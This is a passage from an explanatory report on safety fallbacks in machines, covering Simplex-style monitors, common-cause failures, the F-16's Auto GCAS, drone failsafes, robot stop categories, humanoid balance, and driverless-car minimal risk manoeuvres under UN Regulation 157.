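A separate computer doesn't help if it loses power when the first one does. A second battery with its own wiring makes their power supplies independent, but it adds weight and cost, and the battery can go flat unnoticed.

Sensors are harder to separate. The S3A prototype has two computers but only one set of sensors, which measure the rod's angle and the cart's position. A wrong angle reading would give the advanced controller, the baseline controller and the decision module the same wrong input. A second set of sensors costs money and uses power, and engineers have to decide what the machine should do when the two sets' readings differ.

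Even different types of sensor may fail in the same place. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart that recognised objects with a camera. Its safety monitor included a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, which was meant to cover the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the lidar sometimes missed an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly. This problem had not appeared in the team's simulator.

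Separately written programs can still share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. Bloomfield and colleagues report that in such experiments, adding a second program typically made failures 10 to 100 times rarer. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands. Based on the experiments, they would probably fail together once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands.

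Learned software adds another form of coupling. Wang and colleagues explain that one neural network may both choose actions and predict their consequences. A single error can then make the chosen action dangerous and the prediction wrong, so the network is an unreliable check on its own actions. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that different algorithms or types of sensor reduce such shared failures, but duplicating the computing does not protect against them.

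Retraining can also create a failure that the network shares with its fallback. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detected attacks on computer networks. Its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it got 784 cases wrong that it had previously got right. They warn that the same could happen in a car. Suppose a lidar-based fallback misses a certain kind of object, but the camera network recognises it. If retraining makes the network miss it too, the car loses its only protection against that object, even though the network has improved on average.

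This limits one of the main advantages of the Simplex architecture, although Bloomfield and colleagues did not test it in a car. The baseline's safety proof still holds after the advanced controller is retrained, but engineers have to check again how often the two controllers fail together.

### No way around the switch

This separation is useless if the advanced controller can send commands directly to the motors or brakes, or change the decision module's program or thresholds. The S3A prototype prevents direct commands by connecting the motor only to the trusted hardware. To protect the decision module, Mohan and colleagues recommend making it impossible to reconfigure the FPGA while the machine is running. They suggest that a final product could use a chip with permanently fixed circuits, although engineers couldn't then correct an error in those circuits with a software update.

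Both controllers reach the actuators through the same switch, so if it breaks, neither can control them. Engineers therefore keep the switch simple and verify it thoroughly. In an industrial case study, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009) used model checking, an automated search through a system's possible states, to verify the decision logic before generating the hardware code from it.

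The switch can block only dangers its designers specified. Stuxnet ran motors at 1,410, 2 and 1,604 hertz, outside their normal range of 807 to 1,210 hertz. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that a decision module would have let those commands through if it had not monitored the frequency.

Few machines have every kind of separation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) says that a fully independent second channel for a function as complex as automatic emergency braking is typically "neither economically feasible nor desirable". Engineers usually have to separate individual parts instead and account for what the channels still share.

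### Faults that stay hidden until a demand

A fault in the advanced controller usually shows up quickly because that controller is always in use, but a fault in the fallback may stay hidden for months. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) divides such faults into those the system detects itself during operation, those that only a periodic test reveals, and those that only a real demand reveals.

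Suppose a fallback develops a hidden fault once every 20,000 hours on average, and the car needs it once every 1,000 hours. If only real demands reveal the fault, the fallback will fail on about one demand in 21. If mechanics test it every 40 hours and repair it immediately, a fault lasts 20 hours on average before they find it, and the fallback fails on one demand in 1,000. A self-test every ten hours reduces this to one in 4,000.

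That last figure assumes that the test detects every fault. If it misses 10% of them, those faults remain until a real demand, and the fallback fails on about one demand in 190. Testing more often would barely help. Engineers would have to make the test more thorough, which can be difficult. A parked car can measure the pressure in its brakes, for example, but it can't check how well they stop the car on a wet road. On a spacecraft, some checks are possible only before launch, and the Lunar Trailblazer team missed one involving the solar arrays.

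### How much testing a claim needs

Engineers who claim that a fallback fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000 need about 3,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure probability is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A fallback that fails once in 1,000 demands (*p* = 0.001) has less than a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure, and one that fails more often has an even smaller chance. If a fallback passes them all, engineers therefore say they have 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If it fails once during the tests, they need about 4,740 tests in total to make the same claim. To claim less than one failure in 10,000 demands with the same confidence, they need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

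At one demand per 1,000 hours, 3,000 real demands take three million hours of driving. The fleet of 1,000 cars would need 300 days, during which the engineers could not change the fallback without weakening the evidence. On a test track, one car making 20 emergency stops an hour could complete the tests in 150 hours.

But those stops would provide little evidence about common-cause failures. The test driver triggers the fallback in a car with no faults, so the power faults and blind sensors that cause some real demands are absent. In the example with a 5% share, the fallback could pass all 3,000 track tests and still fail on one real demand in 20. The tests also have to include ice, rain and heavy loads in realistic proportions, because 3,000 stops on dry asphalt would mostly repeat the same test.

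In **fault injection**, engineers deliberately cause a fault and check whether the fallback still works. They might freeze the operating system, cut the power to a sensor or delay a message just as the baseline is about to take over. This can reveal couplings that ordinary tests miss, as long as the engineers choose the right faults. It does not show how often those faults occur in service, so engineers also need records from real operation to estimate the accident rate.

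### Whether a fallback encourages risk

A trusted fallback may lead developers to accept more risk in the main controller. A company might release its planner earlier, or let it drive closer to other cars, because it expects the braking program to step in. In the example with a 5% share, the fallback prevents about 19 out of 20 accidents. If the company then releases a planner that needs the fallback 20 times as often, the car is no safer than with the old planner and no fallback.

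Learned controllers can come to depend on a fallback during training, as some of Phan and colleagues' pendulum networks did. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 neural networks in simulation, with and without runtime assurance. In the two-dimensional version of one task, docking a spacecraft gently with another, networks that trained with a fallback and no penalty for using it succeeded in 92% of attempts. They succeeded in 34% when the researchers switched the fallback off.

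Penalties for each takeover made networks less likely to depend on the fallback but did not always prevent it. In the three-dimensional version, penalised networks succeeded in 89% of attempts with the fallback and 92% without it. In the two-dimensional version, their success still fell from 73% with the fallback to 46% without it. The networks that most consistently did best had trained without a fallback and were penalised for breaking the safety limits. Such training is practical in a simulator, where a crash does no damage.

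Keeping the fallback out of training also has a disadvantage. *FAITH* (2026) found that a controller performed its task worse, and was slightly less safe, when its training did not account for the safety filter that would later adjust its commands.

The best reply to the objection is to hold the main controller to a separate standard, in line with the advice of Hobbs and colleagues. Developers can train the controller with the fallback switched on, penalise takeovers, and then measure in simulation how the controller performs without it. On the road, they can count every takeover as a failure of the planner, even when nobody was in danger. A company that claims one accident in a million hours would then have to show, after each retraining as well as at the start, that its planner needs the fallback no more than once in 1,000 hours.

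## Fallbacks in aircraft, drones and robots

In the F-16 fighter, the main controller is the pilot, and the fallback is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. It is one of the best-documented fallbacks in service. According to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, flying a controllable aircraft into terrain accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Some of these pilots lost consciousness in a tight turn, and others lost track of which way was up.

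### How Auto GCAS recovers an F-16

Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force account of the system, and Hobbs and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The computer takes the aircraft's position and altitude and looks up the surrounding terrain in a digital map stored on board.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
3. It compares that path with the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path stays clear, the pilot keeps control.
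4. As the margin runs out, the system warns the pilot to pull up.
5. If the pilot does nothing and the predicted path touches the buffer, the autopilot rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and climbs at 5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity.
6. Once the aircraft is certain to clear the terrain, the system hands control back and tells the pilot that the manoeuvre has ended.

The system simulates only its one manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state to check whether it would still work, and never calculates a complete recoverable set.

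The automatic recovery has to start late, because fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to decide that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still work.

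Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees over flat ground at 200 metres per second (about 390 knots). It loses 141 metres of height every second. If the roll takes one second, it costs 141 metres. At a constant speed *v*, the 5 g pull-up then costs

(*v*²/*g*) × ln((5 − cos 45°) / 4) = 288 metres

The recovery therefore has to begin at least 430 metres above the ground, but it counts as a nuisance if it begins above about 640 metres. A map that placed the ground 50 metres too low would use up nearly a quarter of the 210 metres between those heights, so the accuracy of the terrain data is one of the system's formal requirements.

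In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 (5,200 to 2,400 metres) in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor told Shapiro that he did not know at first whether the student or the software had saved the jet, but the cockpit recording showed that it was the software.

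### Why preventing collisions comes third

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements, with doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues concede that this order may seem counter-intuitive, but consider it critical to the system's acceptance.

Under the first requirement, the manoeuvre must not injure the pilot or make the aircraft uncontrollable, and the pilot must be able to interrupt the recovery. Auto GCAS therefore does not act during aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too steep an angle to the airflow. It also does not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because an error in the navigation unit, for example, could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

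Because of the second requirement, the system stays inactive during landings, and the pilot can choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying or switch the system off. False alarms are dangerous because pilots may respond by turning Auto GCAS off and losing its protection. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to do this.

Shapiro reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. If those recoveries were independent and representative, engineers could claim with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in about 560 demands. But flights in healthy aircraft, like emergency stops on a test track, provide little evidence about common-cause failures.

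### Saves, and a crash that Auto GCAS did not prevent

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, published by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system, and experts can disagree. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents with the F-22, which has a simpler version of the system that uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counted one. In one of the disputed cases, over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, the system only sounded a warning, and the pilot pulled up himself at 1,430 feet. The Safety Center argued that he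 was disoriented and might have hit the water without the warning.

The evidence is stronger in cases where the pilot was unconscious. Popular Science also reports two such cases over a Nevada test range, in which Auto GCAS took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

On 6 May 2023, an F-16 took off from Osan Air Base in South Korea into thick cloud. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that the aircraft partly lost electrical power about 11 seconds later. The main horizon display kept moving but showed false information and gave no failure warning. It disagreed with the standby display, so the pilot could no longer tell which way was up and descended unintentionally. He ejected 710 feet (216 metres) above the ground with minor injuries, and the $29 million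 aircraft crashed in a field.

This was the kind of accident Auto GCAS is meant to prevent, but the same power loss had disabled both Auto GCAS and the system that lets a disoriented pilot start a recovery manually. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the essential systems failed within 30 seconds of one another. The board could not determine the cause of the power loss.

The crash was a common-cause failure, because one electrical fault both misled the pilot and removed his fallback. Auto GCAS puts "do no harm" first, so it shut down when the pilot needed it. That was probably the right response, since an automatic recovery based on false attitude data might have flown the aircraft into the ground sooner. To help this pilot, Auto GCAS would have needed attitude data from a separate sensor with its own power supply.

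Seven months later, another F-16 crashed off the South Korean coast in poor weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) reports that the jet's navigation system and its backup had both failed. A collision avoidance system that relied on the same navigation data could not have helped either.

The record of saves therefore supports the claim that Auto GCAS works well when the aircraft is functioning properly but the pilot is impaired. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes into terrain, but public counts of saves cannot confirm that figure without an equally careful count of failures. Naval Aviation News (2026) reports that the US Marine Corps pushed for a similar system in its older F/A-18 Hornets after seeing Auto GCAS save F-16 pilots.

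### A fallback that lands the aircraft

Auto GCAS only has to keep an aircraft flying until the pilot can resume control. Garmin, a maker of navigation equipment, sells a system for light aircraft called Autoland, which lands the aircraft if the pilot can't. It starts when the pilot stops responding or when someone on board presses a button. It then chooses an airport, flies there, radios air traffic control and lands.

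This is a much larger task than a roll and a pull-up. The software has to choose a runway the aircraft can reach, fly an approach and land, and each step needs its own verification. But it has minutes instead of seconds, and the aircraft is stopped on the ground when it finishes.

SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* describes Autoland's first use in a real emergency, near Denver in December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure, controllers could not reach the two pilots, and Autoland landed the aircraft safely. The aircraft's owner said that the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned, so the emergency did not test Autoland with an incapacitated crew. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one known real-world activation,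 which is too few to estimate how often the system would fail.

### The ladder of fallbacks on a drone

A drone has no pilot on board to take over, so its designers usually give it several fallbacks. Landing on the spot or releasing a parachute needs less working equipment than flying home, but gives less choice about where the drone comes down. The table shows a typical arrangement for a multirotor, a drone held up by several propellers.

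| Fallback | Typical trigger | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Brief loss of the radio link, or an obstacle ahead | Position sensing, motors, battery |
| Return home | Longer loss of the link, or a battery that is running low | The same, plus enough charge and a clear route |
| Land on the spot | Nearly empty battery, or loss of satellite positioning | Height and attitude sensing, motors |
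| Parachute | Loss of control, for example when the drone tumbles | The release mechanism, the parachute and enough height |

Hovering gives the radio link time to recover, but it uses up the battery, so a low-battery trigger has to override the other rules. In PX4, an open-source autopilot, operators can set the drone to return home when 7% of the charge remains and to land immediately at 5%.

A fixed battery percentage can be the wrong trigger, because the energy a drone needs to get home depends on the wind. Suppose a drone flies at 12 metres per second through the air and travels 3 kilometres with a 5-metre-per-second wind behind it. The outward trip takes about 3 minutes. The return trip against the wind takes just over 7 minutes and uses about 2.4 times as much energy. A drone in wind therefore can't assume, as the ground rover of Phan and colleagues could, that the trip back will use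 no more energy than the trip out. Its trigger has to account for the current wind or keep a reserve for the worst wind in which operators may fly it.

The route home can also be unsafe. Many drones respond to a lost radio link by climbing to a preset height and then flying straight back. If the operator has set that height at 40 metres and a 60-metre crane stands in the way, a drone that was hovering safely can hit the crane unless it can detect and avoid obstacles.

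A drone's parachute has to work when almost everything else has failed, so it needs its own sensor, battery and release mechanism. A drone without lift falls about 20 metres in two seconds, so a parachute that takes that long to open is useless below that height.

In July 2019, a drone's last fallback failed during a demonstration at Goodwood aerodrome in England. The drone, a 95-kilogram prototype of a racing aircraft called the Alauda Airspeeder Mk II, stopped responding to its remote pilot. The ground team operated a kill switch that was supposed to cut the power and bring the drone down at once, but it had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, and fell when its battery ran out. It hit a field about 40 metres from occupied houses and 700 metres outside its permitted area. Nobody was hurt. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation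 Branch found that the makers had not designed, built or tested the aircraft to any recognisable standard.

A kill switch is a crude fallback even when it works, because the drone falls on whatever is below. It protects people only if operators keep the area under the drone empty. At Goodwood, the safety of everyone outside that area depended on the kill switch alone, and when it failed, no automatic fallback stopped the drone's climb.

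A fallback can also fail after its trigger has worked. A delivery drone over Zurich lost control in May 2019 and released its parachute as intended, but the line between the parachute and the drone broke. The drone fell near a group of kindergarten children.

### How an industrial robot stops

An industrial robot arm has an easier task because it is bolted to the floor and can simply stop. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, uses the same categories.

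| Stop category | How the arm stops | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once, and mechanical brakes stop the joints | Off |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm under control, and then the power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm under control and hold it in place | On |

A Category 0 stop needs the least working equipment. Springs close the brakes when the brakes lose power, so this fallback stops the arm even in a power cut. But the joints may stop at different moments, which can take the arm off its planned path, and abrupt braking wears the gears. A suction gripper may also drop what it is carrying.

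A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path, but the motors and their controller have to keep working for a fraction of a second. If they do not slow the arm as planned, the safety system can still cut the power. A category 2 stop lets the arm resume quickly after an interruption, but something has to check that the arm stays still in the meantime.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also distinguishes stops by their purpose. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button, and the stop must be category 0 or 1. A protective stop starts automatically, for example when someone opens a gate in the fence or steps through a light curtain. It may also be category 2 if a safety function monitors the joints. This function, called monitored standstill, cuts the power if the arm moves when it should not.

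Robot makers assign these decisions to safety-rated parts of the controller rather than to the program that plans the arm's movements. These parts read the gate switches and joint sensors, usually through two channels that check each other, and can cut the motors' power whatever the planner commands. The 2011 edition set one general level of reliability for such functions, while the 2025 edition lists the individual safety functions and the performance each needs. A typical requirement is performance level d, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

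These controllers correspond closely to the decision module and baseline of the Simplex architecture. A company can replace the motion planner with a neural network without changing the proof that an open gate cuts the power. It still has to check that the arm's speed and load stay within the limits used to calculate the stopping distance.

Suppose a robot arm with no fence around it moves towards a person at 1 metre per second, and the person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed that designers usually assume. The safety controller takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm covers 0.25. The protective stop must begin while they are at least 0.89 metres apart, plus an allowance for sensor error. If a heavier load doubles the arm's stopping time, that distance rises to 1.52 metres.

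### Why a legged robot cannot just switch off

None of the three stop categories alone makes a standing humanoid safe. If its motors lose power, its knees give way. A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 550 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram toolbox falling from 5.6 metres. Brakes can hold the joints still, but a robot that freezes in mid-stride topples over.

Engineers can describe when a walking robot is able to stop with the **capture point**, the spot on the floor where it would have to place its foot to come to rest:

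*c* = *x* + *v*√(*h*/*g*)

Here *x* is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, *v* its speed, *h* its height above the floor and *g* the acceleration of gravity. For a centre of mass 0.9 metres high, the square root is about 0.3 seconds.

A push that sets a standing robot moving at 0.3 metres per second puts the capture point 9 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass. If the toes reach 12 centimetres forward, the robot can stop by pressing down with them. At 0.7 metres per second, the point is 21 centimetres ahead and the robot has to take a step. The point keeps moving away while the foot is in the air. In a simple model where all the weight rests on one spot under the robot, a step that takes 0.3 seconds has to land 57 centimetres ahead, or 82 centimetres ahead if the push sets the robot moving at 1 metre per second. A robot that can step no further than 60 centimetres would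 recover from the push at 0.7 metres per second but fall after the one at 1 metre per second.

Like the one-number machine in the section on proof methods, a legged robot drifts faster the further its state has drifted. With the motors off, it can neither press down with its toes nor take a step, so its recoverable set contains almost no standing postures.

Designers have several alternatives to cutting the power at once:

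- The robot can stop walking and moving its arms but continue to balance. This resembles a category 2 stop. It works only while the battery, motors and balance controller do.
- It can kneel, sit or lie down before the power goes off, as in a category 1 stop. This takes longer than stopping an arm and needs free floor space.
- If it can no longer stay upright, it can fall in a controlled way, bending its legs to soften the impact and turning away from people.
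- Its operators can hang it from a frame during tests, or keep people further away than it could reach in a fall.

The first two alternatives weaken the usual case for a simple baseline because the fallback needs to balance on two legs as much as the normal program does, and balancing is one of the hardest things the robot does. If the fallback and the normal program use the same balance controller, one mistake in that controller can disable both. A four-legged robot has an advantage because it can lower its body a short distance to the floor and lie there without power.

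Existing standards do not specify which of these responses a robot needs. According to the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobile robots, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that have to balance, and ISO 13482, the service robot standard, does not apply in industrial settings.

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It covers robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, but only in workplaces closed to the public, which excludes homes and shops. A second part will deal with how companies install and use the robots.

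ISO approved the project to write the standard in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. By mid-2026, ISO had circulated a committee draft for comment, an early stage that comes before the wider vote on a draft standard. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). Until then, manufacturers have to justify their choice of fallback with their own risk assessments and any applicable parts of older standards.

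### What makes a fallback easy

A fallback is easiest to build when engineers know the right manoeuvre in advance. Auto GCAS needs only one manoeuvre because the ground does not move and an F-16 can climb steeply. Hobbs and colleagues report that a related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine, since the best escape depends on where the other aircraft is going. Designs for small drones and cargo aircraft, which cannot always climb over a hill, include three or more even to avoid the ground. Engineers must verify each additional manoeuvre, and the decision module can choose the wrong one.

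The manoeuvre also has to fit into the time that remains. The diving F-16 had a window of 1.5 seconds, which is enough for a computer with a stored map but not for a person on the ground. A robot arm can stop in a fraction of a second, so its designers can usually allow enough time by moving the fence or the light curtain further out. The humanoid has the least time, because a push can move it out of its recoverable set before its foot reaches the floor.

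Finally, the machine needs to reach a state that stays safe even if everything else fails. A robot arm with its brakes on and an aircraft parked on a runway are both in such a state. An F-16 in level flight is not, but its pilot can take over after regaining consciousness. A hovering drone is safe only until its battery runs out. Some manufacturers redesign the humanoid itself, mounting its upper body on a wide, wheeled base that stays upright when the power fails.

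## How driverless cars bring themselves to a safe stop

A driverless car's fallback has to use whatever equipment still works to bring the car to a place where it can safely stay. A car parked in a garage, like a robot arm with its brakes on, stays safe even if everything on board fails, but if the car simply brakes to a stop in the middle lane of a motorway, a lorry may hit it from behind.

### Who takes over at each level of automation

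Engineers and regulators classify driving automation using six levels, numbered 0 to 5, which the standards body SAE International defines in its document J3016. At level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and correct the system's mistakes. At level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, for example on a motorway in dry weather. The driver may look away but must take over when the system asks. At level 4, the system needs no driver to take over, because it can handle its own failures within the conditions it was designed for. Driverless robotaxis are level 4 systems.

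The fallback is a person at level 3 and the car itself at level 4. In both cases, the car may end up in a **minimal risk condition**, the stable stopped state it should reach when it cannot continue its trip. The driving that brings it there is called the **minimal risk manoeuvre**.

Some places are better to stop in than others, and United Nations regulators have been writing guidance on this for new rules on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, the proposed text gives four examples: stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway, and driving to the nearest parking spot. An accompanying table ranks these options by how much equipment they need and adds finishing the trip as another option.

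| Option | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes, and enough steering and sensing to follow the lane for a few seconds | Another vehicle hits the car from behind |
| Pull onto the shoulder | The same, plus sensors facing sideways and backwards | A collision during the lane change |
| Leave the road and park | The same, plus the motor, navigation and the ability to handle junctions | A second fault on the way |
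| Finish the trip at reduced speed | Nearly everything, with a substitute for the part that failed | A second fault, over a longer drive |

Finishing the trip does not count as a minimal risk condition, because the car is still moving. Only a fail-operational car can do it, for example one whose other cameras still cover the whole road if one fails.

The last two options keep a faulty car in traffic, but they may be safer than stopping in a motorway lane. If the remaining equipment fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails during a ten-minute drive to a car park is one in 60,000, which may well be smaller than the chance of a collision while standing in the lane for ten minutes. The calculation changes if the first fault can spread, so a car with a failing power supply should stop while it still has brakes.

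### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets exact numbers for one kind of level 3 system, automated lane keeping. It applies only on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 with a top speed of 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

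When the system can no longer continue, the regulation prescribes this sequence:

1. The system asks the driver to take over, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It also turns off any film or game on the car's displays.
2. Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include a vibration.
3. The system keeps driving in the meantime. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it.
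4. If the driver doesn't respond, the minimal risk manoeuvre begins, no earlier than ten seconds after the request.
5. The car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared.
6. The system then switches itself off. The driver cannot reactivate it until the engine has been off and on again.

At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during the ten seconds. It needs another 163 metres to stop at the highest normal deceleration, so it comes to rest 524 metres and 19 seconds after the request. If the system knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must make the request early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

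The braking limit gives the traffic behind a chance to react. Suppose the next driver is also travelling at 130 km/h, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the automated car brakes at 4, that driver needs a gap of only 14 metres to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 8, the driver needs 81 metres, more than the usual two-second gap. The regulation allows full braking only for special purposes, above all when a collision is imminent. It defines a collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 metres per second squared would not prevent it.

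The sixth step is a latched design of the kind Hobbs and colleagues describe. Once the car has stopped itself, it can't drive off just because it no longer detects the problem.

The system also has to ask the driver to take over if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It takes longer to detect that the driver has fallen asleep. The system looks for at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or moving the head, and may use signs up to 30 seconds old. It may then warn the driver for 15 seconds before making the request. With the ten-second wait included, nearly a minute may pass before the car begins to brake. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 2 kilometres in that time.

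That is acceptable only because the lane-keeping system is still working. The regulation has different rules for severe failures, such as a loss of power or a brake fault. The car may then begin the manoeuvre at once and brake harder, but the regulation allows for the possibility that the system can no longer meet its requirements. A carmaker must declare which failures lead to an immediate stop.

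### How slowing down can trap a car in its lane

A car that is going to pull over should not brake too hard before changing lanes, because the slower it is moving, the harder a vehicle approaching in the next lane may have to brake. When the car's rear sensors detect no vehicle in that lane, Regulation 157 requires the system to assume that one is approaching from just beyond their range. Its assumed speed is 30 km/h above the speed limit, capped at 160 km/h. The lane change must not force that vehicle to brake at more than 3.7 metres per second squared.

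On a road with a limit of 110 km/h, a car travelling at 80 km/h needs a clear view of about 55 metres behind it to move into a slower lane, if the other driver takes 0.4 seconds to begin braking. If the car has already slowed to 40 km/h, it needs about 120 metres. (The assumptions for a hard shoulder are milder, since few vehicles drive there.)

The regulation also normally forbids a lane change in the first three seconds of the manoeuvre. A car braking at 4 metres per second squared loses 43 km/h in that time. A car heading for the shoulder therefore has to brake gently at first, while one stopping in its lane can brake at the full rate from the start.

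### How well drivers take over

Most drivers can take hold of the wheel within ten seconds, but some need longer. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton at the University of Southampton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control at 70 miles per hour in non-urgent conditions. Under Regulation 157, a car at that speed could have stopped about 18 seconds after the request to take over, before the slowest driver resumed control.

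In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues found that drivers took control faster when the situation was urgent and when the request to take over included a sound or vibration. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device such as a phone.

A driver who responds quickly is not necessarily in full control. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed over. Simulator results may not match real roads exactly, because drivers there have more to lose, but they weaken the case for relying on the driver alone. A level 3 car needs its own way of stopping, even though a person is officially its fallback. The minimal risk manoeuvre in Regulation 157 provides one.

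### Help from a remote assistant

A robotaxi has no driver on board, but it can contact a person in an operations centre. In **remote assistance**, that person answers a question or suggests a route while the car still does the driving. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over the radio link.

Remote assistance is useful when a car is working properly but doesn't know what to do, for example when a police officer waves it past a red light. It cannot replace an onboard fallback because it depends on a connection and on somebody being free to answer. The car may also reject everything the assistant recommends, as the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. In terms of the Simplex architecture, the assistant is another source of unverified commands, and an onboard check that blocks dangerous suggestions may also block the only one that would free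 the car.

A shortage of assistants can stop most of a fleet. Suppose 20 assistants serve 1,000 robotaxis and spend 30 seconds on each request, so they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends a request once every two hours, or about eight a minute across the fleet, and most cars get an answer immediately.

Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and every moving car sends a request for help once every ten minutes. The queue grows until only 400 cars are moving, because they produce 40 requests a minute, the most the assistants can handle. The other 600 stand still for about 15 minutes each. With 40 assistants, the wait would fall to two and a half minutes. An onboard fallback avoids the queue because every car has its own.

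Smith was writing after Waymo robotaxis stopped in intersections and traffic lanes during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. He suspects that robotaxi companies in general manage such queues badly, which can cause longer delays than the shortage itself. Some of the stopped cars were also blocking others, so assistants would have had to free them in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

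### Should any stop count?

According to Smith, J3016's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard that a stop has to meet. He had been arguing for this for four years when he wrote about the San Francisco traffic jams. Without such a standard, a company could describe almost any standstill as a minimal risk condition and its cars as level 4.

Smith's test is what a car does while it waits for a remote assistant. If it continues safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, it belongs at level 4. If it just pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith considers level 3 arguably the better classification, because the car then depends on a person to get it out of trouble. The definition of a minimal risk condition also matters legally, because several US states require driverless cars to be able to reach one.

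There are good reasons not to ban stops in a traffic lane altogether. A bridge or tunnel may have no shoulder, and a car that has lost its steering can't pull over. Pulling over can also do harm, as it did in 2023 when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. And J3016 only classifies systems. A car can meet its definition of level 4 and still be unsafe, so a regulator might prefer to set the minimum standard in a safety rule.

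A minimum standard could allow for these cases by depending on the car's condition. Regulation 157 is similar in that it calls for the place with the lowest risk achievable under the circumstances, including any system failures. By that measure, a car with failing brakes may stop where it is. Stopping in an intersection because the software is uncertain is much harder to justify when the brakes, steering and sensors all work. However, it would be difficult to prove afterwards that the car could have reached a better place.

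SAE's current wording dates from 2021. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US carmakers' association, was still citing that edition in February 2026. Smith expected a revision to change the term to "mitigated risk condition" and regretted the change. The new UN documents already use that term.

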